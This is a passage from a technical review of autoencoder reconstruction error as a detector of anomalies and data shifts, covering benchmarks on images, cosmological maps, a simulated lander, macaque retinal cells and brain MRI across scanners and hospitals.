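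The gains were much larger on damaged images, with sharp, high-quality photographs as the reference data. The table gives the average AUROC for each type of damage and includes a variational autoencoder (VAE), whose training also keeps the codes close to a standard normal distribution.

| Damage | Ordinary autoencoder | VAE | Push-pull | Push-pull, two stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added noise | 1.000 | 0.998 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
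| Blur | 0.568 | 0.133 | 0.889 | 0.903 |
| Rain | 0.440 | 0.791 | 0.946 | 0.958 |
| Underwater | 0.295 | 0.449 | 0.967 | 0.985 |

The training perturbations included artificial blur and noise but no rain or underwater images, so the method also worked on types of damage absent from training. The VAE's results on blur again showed a bias towards simple inputs, as its squared error on the most strongly blurred images was about a ninth of its error on clean ones. The ordinary autoencoder reconstructed blurred and clean images almost equally well. Push-pull training made the error on strongly blurred images about 20 times as large as on clean ones, but it also raised the error on clean images to about 90 times the ordinary autoencoder's.

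### Weighting the residual by its normal spread

Di Salvo and colleagues replace the squared length of the residual with its squared Mahalanobis distance:

score = Σ (uᵢ · r)² / λᵢ

where r is the residual, the uᵢ are the directions in which reference residuals vary independently, and λᵢ is the variance in each. Suppose the variance is 0.09 in one direction and 0.0009 in another. A deviation of 0.3 in either adds 0.09 to the ordinary error. In the weighted score, it adds 1 in the direction that normally varies and 100 in the one that hardly does.

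This only helps if the variances differ, and in medical images they did. Di Salvo and colleagues extracted features from images of cells with a frozen pretrained network, and fewer than a third of the 384 directions accounted for over 90% of the residual variance. The ratio of outliers' squared residuals to those of reference images was on average 1.64 times larger in the remaining, lower-variance directions than in the high-variance ones.

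The weighting raised the mean AUROC from 0.816 to 0.860 across five test sets of cell images, chest X-rays and skin photographs. Most of this gain only brings the autoencoder level with older methods. The plain distance from a PCA subspace reached 0.850, and a Mahalanobis score that uses class labels reached 0.853.

### Cosmological maps and a simulated lander

Two recent tests use data that are not photographs. The gravity of matter between us and distant galaxies slightly distorts the galaxies' apparent shapes, and astronomers use these distortions to map the matter. Dai, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *FAIR Universe Weak Lensing ML Uncertainty Challenge*, simulated 256 such maps for each of 101 sets of cosmological parameters. Contestants had to pick out test maps made under different physical assumptions, without having seen any examples of them. The task reflects a practical worry that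 the simulations astronomers use to train their models may not match the real sky.

One of Dai and colleagues' baseline detectors is an autoencoder that compresses about 250,000 pixels to eight numbers. They treat unusually small reconstruction errors as suspicious, as well as unusually large ones. This makes sense because autoencoders tend to reconstruct simple inputs well, and a universe with less clumped matter would give a smoother map.

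Checking both ends of the score range makes a detector somewhat less sensitive to anomalies with high scores. In the 50-feature example, a detector that flags only the highest 5% of normal scores catches about 0.2% of the outliers with noise variance 0.008, while one that flags the highest 2.5% and the lowest 2.5% catches about 16% of them. But for anomalies 0.5 off the plane, the share caught falls from 70% to about 59%.

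The challenge scores a detector by the share of outliers it catches, averaged over false alarm rates between 0.1% and 5%. Random guessing gets 0.0128. The autoencoder got 0.1307, and a detector based on a neural network trained to estimate the cosmological parameters got 0.1053. Both did worse than the power spectrum, a standard summary of how clumped the matter is at each scale, which got 0.2143.

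Mittag and colleagues tested detectors on a simulated spacecraft landing, in which a program trained by trial and error (reinforcement learning) controls the engines. They fitted eight detectors on 30 normal flights and then introduced nine kinds of fault, such as a noisy sensor or a stuck engine control, a third of the way through a flight. Because some scores rise during a flight even when nothing is wrong, they compared each faulty flight with a normal one at the same moments. Without this precaution, one detector appeared to find faults in flights that had none, with an AUROC of 0.812.

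The autoencoder had an average AUROC of 0.705 and was not the best detector for any fault. At a threshold that caught 95% of the faulty moments, it also flagged 67% of the normal ones. The best detector, with an average AUROC of 0.874, predicted the craft's next state from its current state and the engine command, then measured the prediction error. It was particularly useful when the fault changed how the craft responded, since each state might then look normal on its own. But its alarm threshold was so high that it took an average of 272 steps to raise an alarm, compared with 130 for the autoencoder.

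| Test | Plain reconstruction error | Best detector | Rank of plain reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical images, five sets | AUROC 0.816 | 0.860, weighted residual | 6th of 9 |
| Cosmological maps | Score 0.131 | 0.214, power spectrum | 2nd of 3 |
| Simulated lander, nine faults | AUROC 0.705 | 0.874, prediction of the next state | 5th of 8 |

Plain reconstruction error beat chance in all three comparisons but was never the best method. The medical comparison comes from the developers of the winning method, who had more reason to tune their own detector than the competing ones.

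### Outliers from a new source

In most of these experiments, the outliers come from another dataset that differs from the reference data in many ways at once. House numbers differ from CIFAR-10 photographs in subject, camera, cropping and background. A high AUROC does not show which of these differences raised the outliers' scores, or how the detector would score CIFAR-10's subjects photographed with another camera. Testing on thousands of house numbers does not help, because they all come from one dataset, just as inputs from one batch share one offset.

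Testing how a detector handles a new source requires four groups of data: normal inputs and anomalies from the old source, and normal inputs and anomalies from the new one. Tests across collections usually have only normal inputs from the old source and a group that is new in both source and kind. The lander benchmark has normal and faulty flights of the same craft, but no fault-free flights of a second craft that flies slightly differently.

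Di Salvo and colleagues included data from new sources, but as outliers that the detector should flag. Their method distinguished cell images taken on other devices from the reference images with an AUROC of 0.934, and X-rays of children from those of adults with an AUROC of 0.940. A pathologist who wants the score to respond to disease and ignore the device would want an AUROC of 0.5, or chance, on the first test. In their skin test, the outliers were a different type of lesion from the same collection as the reference images, and the AUROC was only 0.592.

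## One animal as reference: retinal cells from three macaques

Chang, Zikry and Allen (2026), in *MEDAL*, trained an autoencoder on retinal cells from one macaque, then held it fixed and scored cells from two others. Peng, Shekhar and colleagues (2019), in *Molecular Classification and Comparative Taxonomics of Foveal and Peripheral Cells*, had collected the cells for a survey of the primate retina and found every cell type in every animal. The new cells therefore differ from the reference data in their source animal and in how the laboratory handled its tissue, but include no new cell types.

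### Gene expression and its maps

An animal's cells carry nearly the same genes but use different ones. Single-cell RNA sequencing counts the RNA copies of each gene in each cell, which turns a cell into a list of numbers. In Peng and colleagues' data, the list has 36,162 entries, most of them zero. Bipolar cells, which relay signals from the light-sensing cells, showed activity in about 750 genes on average, and ganglion cells, which send signals on to the brain, showed it in about 4,000.

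Biologists usually view such data on a map made with a method such as t-SNE or UMAP, two popular choices. Each cell is a point on the map, and cells with similar lists lie close together, so cells of one type tend to form a cluster. The user chooses roughly how many neighbours each cell should stay close to. The map breaks into fragments if this number is too small, and different types are pushed together if it is too large.

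Many of these methods give no general formula for placing a new cell on the map and no way to convert a point on the map back into gene activities. PCA has both, so one can measure its reconstruction error on new data. Chang and colleagues add both to any map by training an autoencoder to imitate it.

### Forcing the code to match the map

Unlike an ordinary autoencoder, which learns its own codes, MEDAL requires each cell's code to be the cell's position on the map. The procedure has five steps.

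1. Fit the map to the training cells only, which gives each cell xᵢ a position zᵢ.
2. Shift the map so that its centre is at zero, and rescale it so that the root-mean-square distance of the cells from the centre is 1.
3. Train the encoder E to put each training cell at its position, and the decoder D to rebuild the cell's gene activity from that position.
4. Discard the network if its positions do not match the map almost exactly.
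5. Freeze the network and use the reconstruction error of each new cell as its score.

Step 3 combines two losses, both averaged over the training cells:

distillation loss = average of ‖E(xᵢ) − zᵢ‖²

reconstruction loss = average of ‖xᵢ − D(E(xᵢ))‖²

Training minimises λ × (distillation loss) + (reconstruction loss), where λ sets the penalty for codes that don't match the map. Suppose the network could lower its reconstruction loss by 0.5 by moving every code by 0.1, which adds 0.01 to the distillation loss. With λ = 10, the move adds only 0.1 to the penalty, so the total loss falls and training would pull the codes away from the map. With λ = 10,000, it adds 100, far more than the 0.5 reduction, so the codes would stay close to the map. Chang and colleagues try weights of 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 and choose one large enough to match the map reliably. On three test collections, larger weights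 lowered the distillation loss by orders of magnitude and raised the reconstruction loss only modestly.

They accept a network only if its distillation loss is at most 9 × 10⁻⁶. Since the rescaled map has a typical radius of 1, this allows a typical mismatch of 0.003, such as a code of (0.503, −0.200) for a cell at (0.500, −0.200). The limit is strict because a looser one would mix error from the network's failure to imitate the map with error from the information the map discards. The code layer is linear because a ReLU could not produce negative coordinates.

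Chang and colleagues checked whether the constraint itself creates errors by using PCA as the map on handwritten digits. With linear layers throughout, MEDAL had exactly the same reconstruction error as PCA at every code length, as expected of a linear autoencoder. With nonlinear hidden layers, MEDAL did worse than an ordinary autoencoder when the code had very few numbers, and as well or better when it had more. This check relies on PCA having a known correct reconstruction error, which t-SNE and UMAP do not have.

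Matching a map also changes what the score measures. Ordinary training pushes the encoder towards the nearest point on the learned manifold, but in MEDAL the map determines the codes, so a cell's score can be much higher than its squared distance from the manifold. Only the training cells are matched to the map, so a cell from another animal may land on a part of it where the decoder has had no training.

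### High errors in familiar cells

Chang and colleagues first used MEDAL to choose between maps of a single collection, which provides a baseline for the macaque test. For one collection, of 25,052 cells from the small freshwater polyp Hydra, they varied the perplexity, t-SNE's setting for the number of neighbours, and compared the errors on held-out cells. MEDAL selected a perplexity of 499, while three earlier methods for judging maps selected values at the ends of the range, 5 in one case and 4,999 in the other two. The whole comparison took 43 minutes with MEDAL and 63 to 351 minutes with the others.

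On the Hydra map, the error was highest in stinging cells, epithelial cells of the foot and male germ cells. The same cell types had high errors on a t-SNE map with a perplexity of 5 and on a UMAP, so the pattern does not depend on one choice of map. Chang and colleagues cautiously suggest that two dimensions cannot represent the complex gene activity of cells that are developing or highly specialised.

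The second collection has 23,822 cells from two areas of the mouse cortex, mostly neurons. The error was highest in endothelial cells, which line blood vessels, and in other non-neuronal cells, and this was again true on other maps. These cells form small groups that differ strongly from the neurons, and the map mostly reflects variation among neurons.

In both collections, the high errors came from familiar kinds of cell that a two-number code represents badly, not from a new subject. If non-neuronal cells made up 4% of the reference cells and all had higher errors than the neurons, a single threshold at the 95th percentile would flag every healthy non-neuronal cell of the reference animal but only about 1% of its neurons. This is another reason, besides the effect of a changed mix of cells, to compare new cells only with reference cells of the same type.

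Chang and colleagues first reduced the gene counts to 500 principal components for Hydra and 1,000 for the mouse, so the score covers only the variation that these components keep. They do not mention this step for the macaque data. If they used it there too, the score would miss any difference between animals that lay outside the retained components.

### Cells from a second and a third macaque

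Chang and colleagues describe the macaque data as about 48,000 cells from three animals, M1, M2 and M3. A t-SNE map of all the cells looked orderly when coloured by cell type, but colouring it by animal showed strong differences between animals across the whole map.

They then fitted a map and an autoencoder to training cells from M1 and scored three batches: held-out M1 cells, a mixture of held-out M1 cells and M2 cells, and a mixture of held-out M1 cells and M3 cells. In all three batches, the M1 cells landed in the expected places on the map and had low errors. The M2 and M3 cells were displaced on the map and had higher errors. Finally, they trained on M2 and scored M1.

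| Reference animal | New animal | Cells whose error rose most |
|---|---|---|
| M1 | M2 | Microglia, endothelial cells and pericytes |
| M1 | M3 | Müller glia and endothelial cells, then rods |
| M2 | M1 | Non-neuronal cells |

Microglia are the immune cells of nervous tissue, pericytes wrap small blood vessels, Müller glia support the neurons of the retina, and rods detect dim light. All but the rods are non-neuronal, a broad group that already had high errors in the mouse cortex. But Chang and colleagues compared each type in M2 with held-out cells of the same type from M1, so the rise cannot come from the general difficulty of reconstructing such cells or from a different mix of types in the second animal.

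The ranking of cell types is less certain because it depends on whether the rise in error is measured in absolute or proportional terms. For example, if the typical error rose from 1 to 1.5 for bipolar cells and from 4 to 5 for microglia, microglia would have the larger absolute increase (1 against 0.5), but bipolar cells would have the larger proportional increase (50% against 25%). The published plots use a logarithmic scale, which shows proportional changes, but the text does not define what counts as the largest shift.

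### A map without a warning

UMAP's software includes a function, umap.transform, that places new cells on an existing map. It finds the reference cells most similar to each new cell and starts the new cell from a weighted average of their positions. Every new cell therefore gets a place among the reference cells, however poorly it matches them. When Chang and colleagues used the function to place cells from M2 and M3 on the M1 map, the cells could look as if they belonged there. The problem showed up in the reconstruction error but not in the coordinates.

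The user's aim determines whether the placement by umap.transform is a failure. A biologist labeling a new animal's cells by type would like its rods to land among the reference rods, and may find displaced cells harder to label. One comparing gene activity between animals, however, needs to know that the new cells differ.

Chang and colleagues also don't compare their method with another detector of shifts, only with other ways of judging maps. An obvious alternative score of unfamiliarity would be a cell's distance from its nearest reference cells, which umap.transform already computes to place the cell. Another could be the distance from a PCA subspace, which beat an unweighted autoencoder on medical images in Di Salvo and colleagues' tests. The macaque results show that the reconstruction error responds to a new animal, but not whether a simpler score would respond as well.

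### No detection rate

The paper gives no threshold, detection rate or AUROC for the shift between animals. Its evidence is maps coloured by error and plots of the errors for each cell type. These show that errors were generally higher in the new animals, but a higher typical error can go with very different detection rates.

Suppose the typical M2 cell has twice the error of the typical M1 cell, and the logarithms of the errors are normally distributed with the same spread in both animals. The table shows the result for two spreads. A spread of a factor of 2 means that about two thirds of M1 cells have between half and twice the typical error.

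| Spread of the errors within an animal | AUROC, M2 against M1 | M2 cells flagged when 5% of M1 cells are |
|---|---|---|
| Factor of 2 | 0.76 | 26% |
| Factor of 1.25 | 0.99 | 93% |

A few hundred cells would be more than enough to detect the new animal even with the wider spread, but a user could discard unreliable cells one by one only with the narrower spread.

The results also don't measure how well the method works without labels. Chang and colleagues placed and scored the cells without subject labels, but they used those labels to select M1's cells for training and, afterwards, to establish that the high errors in the mixtures belonged to the other animal. They then used cell-type labels to trace the rise to microglia and blood-vessel cells. If these are the labels published with the data, they also depend on the new animals, because Peng and colleagues grouped the cells of all animals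 together after removing differences associated with the animal. A laboratory that received M2's cells without annotations would see only a region of high error on the map, and would have to find out which cells were in it.

No other group appears to have published a test of MEDAL yet, so the only figures on shifts between subjects are the developers' own.

### Biology or handling

Chang and colleagues consider it plausible that the non-neuronal cells differ between subjects, because immune and blood-vessel cells often vary more between individuals than neurons do. Tissue preparation also strongly affects these cells, and the data cannot easily separate the two explanations because any effect of preparing M2's tissue would appear only in M2's cells.

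Peng and colleagues received eyes from macaques that had reached the end of unrelated studies at other institutions. Surgeons removed some eyes under deep anaesthesia before death, and others up to 45 minutes after it. Some eyes went whole into an ice-cold solution, while others were first cut open and put into the solution at room temperature. To separate the tissue into single cells, the laboratory treated it with papain, an enzyme that digests the proteins between cells. It digested the foveae of M1 and M2 at 37°C and those of M3 and M4 at 22°C. (The fovea is the small central region of the retina that provides sharp vision.)

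Digesting tissue with an enzyme can change gene activity before it is measured. In *Dissection of artifactual and confounding glial signatures by single-cell sequencing*, Marsh, Walker and colleagues (2022) prepared mouse brain cells with and without the enzyme, and with and without drugs that stop cells from switching genes on. The effect was strongest in microglia, where one cluster consisted almost entirely of cells digested without the drugs. In a separate experiment with four samples, a delay during sorting left one at room temperature for longer, and only that sample showed the same change.

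If each of those four samples had come from a different subject, the delay would have looked like a trait of one individual. Marsh and colleagues also found a similar signature in postmortem human brains, and it varied greatly between people.

Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *A two-pronged strategy eliminates dissociation artifacts for high-fidelity neuroimmune single-cell transcriptomics*, also digested mouse brain with papain. They found the change in about 30% of microglia after conventional preparation and in under 2% after a protocol with protective drugs. It also appeared in smooth muscle cells, which surround blood vessels, and in other immune cells. Digestion temperature may matter too. In mouse kidney, *Systematic assessment of tissue dissociation and storage biases* compared digestion at 37°C with digestion on ice, using a different enzyme for each, and found 71 genes much more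 active after the warm treatment and 5 much more active after the cold one.

Digestion temperature probably does not fully explain the differences between the macaques. If Chang and colleagues' animals have the same numbers as Peng and colleagues' foveal samples, which their description does not confirm, then M1 and M2 were digested at the same temperature and still differed. With that numbering, the microglia also fit the temperature explanation badly, because they stand out when M1 is compared with M2 but are not among the most shifted cells when M1 is compared with M3, which was digested at a different temperature. Other differences in handling, such as the time between death and dissection, may also have contributed.

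Peng and colleagues' maps of the light-sensing cells and of the non-neuronal cells showed subgroups, which they attributed to batch effects after failing to find real subtypes. All the most shifted cells in Chang and colleagues' tests belong to these two classes. Before grouping cells by type, Peng and colleagues used regression to remove differences associated with the animal. This hardly changed most genes but changed about 30 a lot, so much of the difference between animals may have been concentrated in a small number of genes.

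It is also unclear which cells the autoencoder saw. Chang and colleagues describe cells from both the fovea and the outer retina of rhesus macaques, but the database record they cite, *Molecular specification of cell types underlying central and peripheral vision in primates* (2019), contains only foveal cells from a different species, the crab-eating macaque. Peng and colleagues found that a typical non-neuronal or ganglion cell type differed between fovea and outer retina in 130 genes, compared with 13 for the neurons that connect cells within the retina. If the mix of foveal and outer retinal cells varied between animals, the non-neuronal cells could therefore have shown a large rise even if the animals themselves did not differ. Ganglion cells should then have shown one too, but they are not among the most shifted cells, which makes this explanation somewhat less likely.

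### More animals, and more than one sample from each

Each animal's cells were also processed as several samples. *Deep learning enables accurate clustering with batch effect removal*, which reanalysed the bipolar cells from this survey, distinguishes batch effects at three levels: animal (four), region (two) and sample (30). Chang and colleagues set aside 20% of each collection for testing and do not mention holding out whole samples. M1's test cells therefore probably came from the same samples as its training cells and shared their offsets. That makes the baseline too low, because some of the gap between M1 and M2 might also appear between two samples from M1. Training on some of M1's samples and testing on another would measure this part of the gap.

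A further experiment could separate the effect of the animal from the effect of the handling. A laboratory could digest one of a macaque's retinas at 37°C and the other at 22°C, then compare their scores to see how much temperature matters within the same animal. Processing one retina from each of several animals side by side would show how much the scores still differ between animals when the handling is the same.

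Three animals are also too few to establish how much a normal new animal should raise the score. The three tests in the table involve only two pairs of animals, since M1 against M2 and M2 against M1 compare the same two. A laboratory that wants an alarm for unusual animals, and not for every new one, could set the threshold at the highest average score among the normal new animals it has seen. If it has seen k of them and the next is also normal, the chance of a false alarm is 1/(k + 1). That is one in three with two animals and 5% with 19.

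The existing data could help explain the extra error in M2's microglia. Chang and colleagues report the error for each cell type, but the residuals used to compute it can also be examined gene by gene, after conversion from principal components if those were the inputs. Marsh and colleagues and Yan and colleagues both published lists of genes that digestion switches on, including *Fos*, *Jun* and the heat-shock gene *Hspa1a*. If most of the extra error came from these genes, handling would be the more likely cause. If they contributed little, a difference between the animals themselves would be more plausible, although a difference in handling could also have affected other genes.

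## New patients, scanners and hospitals in medical imaging

The macaque cells contained no disease, but in medical imaging the aim is usually to find it. A patient's scan often comes from a different scanner or hospital than the healthy scans in the training data. A high score may then reflect the disease, the scanner or ordinary differences between people.

### Two uses of the residual

Researchers train the autoencoder on scans of healthy people and use its errors in two ways. To mark lesions, they compute the error at every pixel (or voxel, the three-dimensional equivalent) and mark places where it exceeds a threshold. They hope the network will replace a tumour with healthy-looking tissue, so that the errors outline the tumour. To give each person a single score, they average the error over the entire image, or over a list of measurements such as the volumes of brain regions.

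The usual measure of a lesion map's accuracy is the Dice score, which is twice the overlap between the marked region and the true lesion, divided by the sum of their sizes. If a lesion fills 10 cubic centimetres and the detector marks 20, of which 8 lie inside the lesion, the Dice score is 16/30, or about 0.53.

The average reconstruction error over a whole image can rise more with a new scanner than with a small lesion. Suppose an image has 100,000 pixels with an average error of 0.05. A lesion of 500 pixels with an error of 0.5 raises the average to about 0.052, while a new scanner that increases every error by 10% raises it to 0.055. *Learning Pathology-Sensitive Representations for Unsupervised Retinal OCT Anomaly Detection* (2026), a study of eye scans, therefore averages only the largest 5% of errors in each image. If that average is normally 0.1, the lesion raises it to about 0.14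 and the scanner raises it to 0.11.

### Tumours or a different scanner

In *The OOD Blind Spot of Unsupervised Anomaly Detection*, Heer, Postels and colleagues (2021) trained a VAE on brain scans of 653 healthy people from CamCAN, a British study of ageing. The training scans were all T2-weighted, a type of magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) in which fluid looks bright. The team then scored scans from BraTS, a public collection from patients with brain tumours, taken on other scanners with other settings. The score was the mean absolute error per pixel in one slice, or cross-section, of the brain.

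| Comparison | AUROC | AUROC after brightness matching |
|---|---|---|
| BraTS slices without tumour against CamCAN slices | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| BraTS slices with tumour against CamCAN slices | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| BraTS slices with tumour against tumour-free slices from both sources | 0.72 | 0.74 |

Tumour-free slices scored higher than slices from the training source in 84% of pairs. Researchers often try to remove scanner differences by matching each person's distribution of brightness values to a reference person's. Heer and colleagues found that this hardly changed the result.

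The detector did worse within BraTS than the 0.72 in the last row suggests. An AUROC against a mixed group is the weighted average of the AUROCs against its parts. Tumour slices reached 0.92 against CamCAN slices, so their AUROC against tumour-free BraTS slices must have been below 0.72. If the mixture contained equal numbers from the two sources, it would be 0.52, close to chance. When Heer and colleagues instead added bright artificial blobs to CamCAN scans, which kept the source the same, the AUROC against unaltered CamCAN slices was 0.87.

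They also tried to tell the two causes apart by how the error was distributed. A tumour should produce error in a small region, while a change of scanner should produce it across the whole brain. A score based on this reached only 0.65 for finding tumours, lower than the plain error. A score computed from several networks separated BraTS slices from CamCAN slices with an AUROC of 0.91, but reached only 0.62 for finding tumours. Heer and colleagues suggest first using such a score to filter out scans from unfamiliar sources, then looking for lesions only in the remaining scans.

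The tumour-free slices came from patients with tumours, and a tumour can make tissue swell or shift elsewhere in the brain. Some of the 0.84 may therefore be due to the disease and not the scanner.

### When one site supplies the patients

Heer and colleagues could not avoid this ambiguity, because they knew of no public collection of brain scans that included both healthy people and patients. The problem was common. In *Scale-Space Autoencoders for Unsupervised Anomaly Segmentation in Brain MRI* (2020), all 100 healthy training subjects were scanned on one Philips machine, while the 26 patients with glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour, were scanned on Siemens machines. If those patients score higher, a reader cannot tell from the scores alone how much of the difference is due to the tumour. The study also included multiple sclerosis scans from both makes, which at least allowed a comparison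 of one disease across them.

Suppose healthy people at site A have an average score of 1.0 and patients at site B have an average of 1.6. The difference of 0.6 could come from the disease, the site, or both. If healthy people at site B average 1.5, the disease accounts for only 0.1 at that site.

AUROC can also be misleading when site and disease are only partly correlated. Suppose 90% of the patients and 10% of the healthy people come from site B, and the detector gives everyone at B the same high score and everyone at A the same low score, regardless of disease. If we pick a patient and a healthy person at random, there is an 81% chance that the patient comes from B and the healthy person from A, so the patient scores higher. There is an 18% chance that both come from the same site and their scores tie. Ties count as half, so the AUROC is 0.81 + 0.09 = 0.90.

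### Bright lesions

A lesion map can also look better than it is because many lesions are bright. Meissen, Kaissis and Rueckert (2021) showed in *Challenging Current Semi-Supervised Anomaly Segmentation Methods for Brain MRI* that putting a threshold on the brightness of FLAIR scans gave better lesion maps than several trained detectors. FLAIR is a type of MRI that darkens the fluid around the brain and makes many lesions stand out.

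A year later, Meissen, Wiestler and colleagues (2022) offered an explanation in *On the Pitfalls of Using the Residual Error as Anomaly Score*. An autoencoder also makes errors on healthy tissue, and these can easily exceed its errors on a lesion. *MedIAnomaly* (2024), a comparison of detectors for medical images, adds that this can happen with lesions of moderate brightness even if the network successfully reconstructs them as healthy tissue.

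Suppose brightness runs from 0 to 1 and healthy tissue has a value of 0.5. The network replaces every lesion perfectly with healthy tissue, but it blurs the edges of the brain's folds, causing errors of up to 0.15. A lesion with a brightness of 0.9 leaves a residual of 0.4 and stands out. A lesion with a brightness of 0.55 leaves a residual of 0.05, less than the largest errors at the blurred edges. Thresholding the residual then finds the same lesions as thresholding brightness would.

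Recent results limit the first of these findings. *MIRTO* (2026), a protocol for evaluating lesion detectors on brain MRI, compared methods under the same volume budget. Methods based on residuals beat a threshold on T2 brightness by 0.28 to 0.46 in Dice score. FLAIR brightness, which the models had not seen, never beat the residual methods in Dice score. Its AUROC was higher than theirs when computed for each person and then averaged, but not when computed on the pooled voxels of all patients.

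*MIRTO* suggests that this reversal arises because brightness was rescaled separately for each person. Suppose healthy voxels reach 2 in one patient and 1 in another, and lesions are at 2.5 and 1.5. Each patient's lesion is brighter than all of that patient's healthy tissue, but some of the first patient's healthy tissue is brighter than the second patient's lesion, so no single threshold separates lesions from healthy tissue in both patients.

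### Healthy people on other scanners

In *Bias in Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Brain MRI*, Bercea, Puyol-Antón and colleagues (2023) warned that researchers commonly attribute every difference from the training data to disease and overlook the effects of scanner, age, sex and race. Frotscher, Baumgartner and Wolfers (2025) measured several of these effects in *Deep Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Brain Imaging*. They trained eight detectors on about 3,000 scans of healthy people from six scanners, and fixed each detector's threshold using 92 separate scans with lesions. Unlike Heer and colleagues, they had scans of healthy people from other sources.

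The table gives the share of voxels that five of the detectors wrongly flagged in three groups of healthy people. Tesla (T) is the unit of magnet strength, and the training data contained few 1.5 T scans. Frotscher and colleagues consider the last group, from the TCP study, similar to the training data.

| Detector | How it works | Other sites, 1.5 T | Other sites, 3 T | TCP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
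| IterMask | Rebuilds hidden parts of the image | 16.0% | 14.2% | 1.7% |
| ANDi | Removes added noise from the image | 0.48% | 0.58% | 0.38% |
| Disyre | Repairs artificial lesions | 0.08% | 0.20% | 0.04% |
| FAE | Autoencoder on a pretrained network's features | 1.44% | 1.23% | 0.22% |
| PatchCore | Distance to stored features of healthy scans | 1.84% | 0.47% | 0.03% |

FAE is the closest of these to a plain autoencoder on pixels, but it reconstructs features and measures the error by structural similarity instead of squared error. It flagged more than six times as many healthy voxels on the 1.5 T scans as on TCP. The groups also differed in age and other respects, so the scanner may not explain the whole increase.

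In a second test, Frotscher and colleagues compared 262 scans of stroke patients from scanners represented in the training data with 227 from other scanners. They compared patients with similar lesion volumes, because otherwise a hospital that treats larger strokes would seem to have easier scans. Among the quarter of patients with the largest lesions, three of the four detectors that reconstruct images had significantly lower Dice scores on unfamiliar scanners. Of the four that use pretrained features, only FAE did significantly worse at any lesion size. They conclude that methods based on features are more robust to a change of scanner, but this result covers only Dice scores in stroke patients. In healthy people, PatchCore's false positives rose almost sixtyfold from TCP to the 1.5 T scans, although from a very low rate.

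Even among 725 healthy people scanned on one machine, all eight detectors flagged more voxels in older people than in younger ones, and more in men than in women. On one type of scan, FAE flagged an average of 1.05% of voxels in men and 0.60% in women. More training data did not solve these problems. When Frotscher and colleagues trained on 3% of the scans, most detectors had nearly the same Dice scores and the same false positive rates on TCP as when trained on all of them.

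### Rebuilding healthy tissue and failing to rebuild disease

Users who have no scans with lesions often choose the network that reconstructs healthy scans best. Senellart, Solal and colleagues (2026) found in *Mitigating the Reconstruction-Detection Trade-off in VAE-based Unsupervised Anomaly Detection* that this network can be the worst detector. They used scans from 302 healthy people, made with PET, which shows how much sugar each part of the brain consumes. A patient's scan has no healthy version to compare it with, so they took scans of other healthy people and artificially lowered the activity in the regions that Alzheimer's disease affects.

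For each network, they could then measure the error on a healthy scan and the difference between the reconstruction of the altered scan and the original healthy scan. This difference is small if the network repairs the damage. In a VAE, the setting β determines how strongly training keeps the codes close to a standard normal distribution. The table gives results for the milder of the two simulated severities. Average precision is the share of flagged voxels that belong to the altered region, averaged over thresholds.

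| Network | Error on healthy scans (thousandths) | Error on altered scans, relative to healthy | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 1.14 | 1.48 | 48% |
| β = 10 | 1.18 | 1.42 | 51% |
| β = 50 | 1.26 | 1.37 | 56% |
| Sparse VAE | 1.20 | 1.31 | 56% |

With β = 1, the network reconstructed healthy scans best and found the altered regions worst. The sparse VAE, which learns to rely less on code numbers it does not need, largely avoided this trade-off. Results still varied widely across 30 networks with the same settings but different random starting weights. The networks that gave altered and healthy scans the most similar codes repaired the damage best.

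The differences between networks disappeared when Senellart and colleagues gave each person a single score. Each person's average error distinguished 50 healthy people from 50 real Alzheimer's patients with an AUROC of about 0.81 for every network. So the evidence for the trade-off comes from lesion maps of simulated disease. The study didn't test whether a change of scanner affects the trade-off.

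### One score per person

In psychiatry and neurology, researchers call a model of the healthy range a normative model, and they use a person's reconstruction error to measure distance from that range. *Using deep autoencoders to identify abnormal brain structural patterns in neuropsychiatric disorders* found lower errors in healthy people than in patients in two independent collections of scans. *Using normative modelling to detect disease progression in mild cognitive impairment* found higher scores in Alzheimer's patients than in healthy people in each of five collections, although ordinary classifiers usually did somewhat better. Comparing people within the same collection reduces the influence of the source, but does not measure how much a healthy person's score depends on the source.

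In *Neurofind*, Vieira, Baecker and colleagues (2025) trained an autoencoder on the volumes of 101 brain regions in 3,362 healthy adults. Before scoring, they correct the volumes for scanner differences with a program that predicts the correction from 68 measures of image quality. The program therefore needs only one scan from a new scanner, but may fail if the image quality is unusual. To score a person, they subtract the training group's median reconstruction error from the person's error and divide by the interquartile range, the width of the middle half of the training errors. A score below 0.26 counts as within the norm.

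| Group | Median score | Within the norm |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy people, training data | 0 | More than half |
| Healthy people, Alzheimer's study | 0.91 | 25.9% |
| Alzheimer's patients | 2.46 | 3.4% |
| Healthy people, schizophrenia studies | 1.10 | 20.6% |
| Schizophrenia patients | 1.38 | 15.8% |

Even after the scanner correction, about three quarters of the healthy people in the new studies fell outside the norm. The median difference between the schizophrenia patients and the training group was 1.38, but healthy people from the same studies already differed from the training group by 1.10. The remaining difference of 0.28 was not statistically significant. For Alzheimer's disease, a large difference of 1.55 remained.

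The scanner may not be the main reason healthy people scored higher in the new studies. The median of zero came from people the network had trained on, which lowers their errors. The healthy people in the Alzheimer's study were also older, with a median age of 71, compared with 52 in the training data. Whatever the cause, Vieira and colleagues advise users always to include comparable healthy people with their patients. *Analysing heterogeneity in Alzheimer’s Disease using multimodal normative modelling on ATN biomarkers* similarly standardises the errors of patients in its second group against those of healthy people in the same group.

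Correcting the inputs beforehand may also leave effects of age and sex in the score. *Breaking the norm*, a study of depression and anxiety, used linear regression to remove the effects of age, sex and scanning site from the autoencoder's inputs. The reconstruction errors were still widely associated with age and sex, so the study corrected the errors as well. One possible reason is that linear regression removes differences in averages but not in spread. If older people's brains vary more around the same average, their squared errors will still be larger, just as a noisier instrument raised the score in the linear model even without an offset.

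### Distances in the bottleneck

A new scanner can change the latent code without changing the reconstruction error. Guillon, Chavas and colleagues (2024) compared the latent code and the reconstruction error in *Identification of rare cortical folding patterns using unsupervised deep learning*. They trained a VAE on the folds of the brain's surface in healthy young adults, all scanned on one machine. Its input was a map of each point's distance to the nearest fold, which removes most information about brightness.

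Guillon and colleagues then scored 19 healthy people from an epilepsy study that used a weaker scanner. Their codes lay at the margin of the reference group. Their reconstruction errors did not differ significantly from the reference group's (p = 0.41 after correction for several tests), but a sample this small could easily miss a moderate difference. For seven healthy children from another study, the p-values were 0.034 and 0.017 for the two halves of the brain. Guillon and colleagues treat these children as similar to the adults, though the p-values may indicate a difference.

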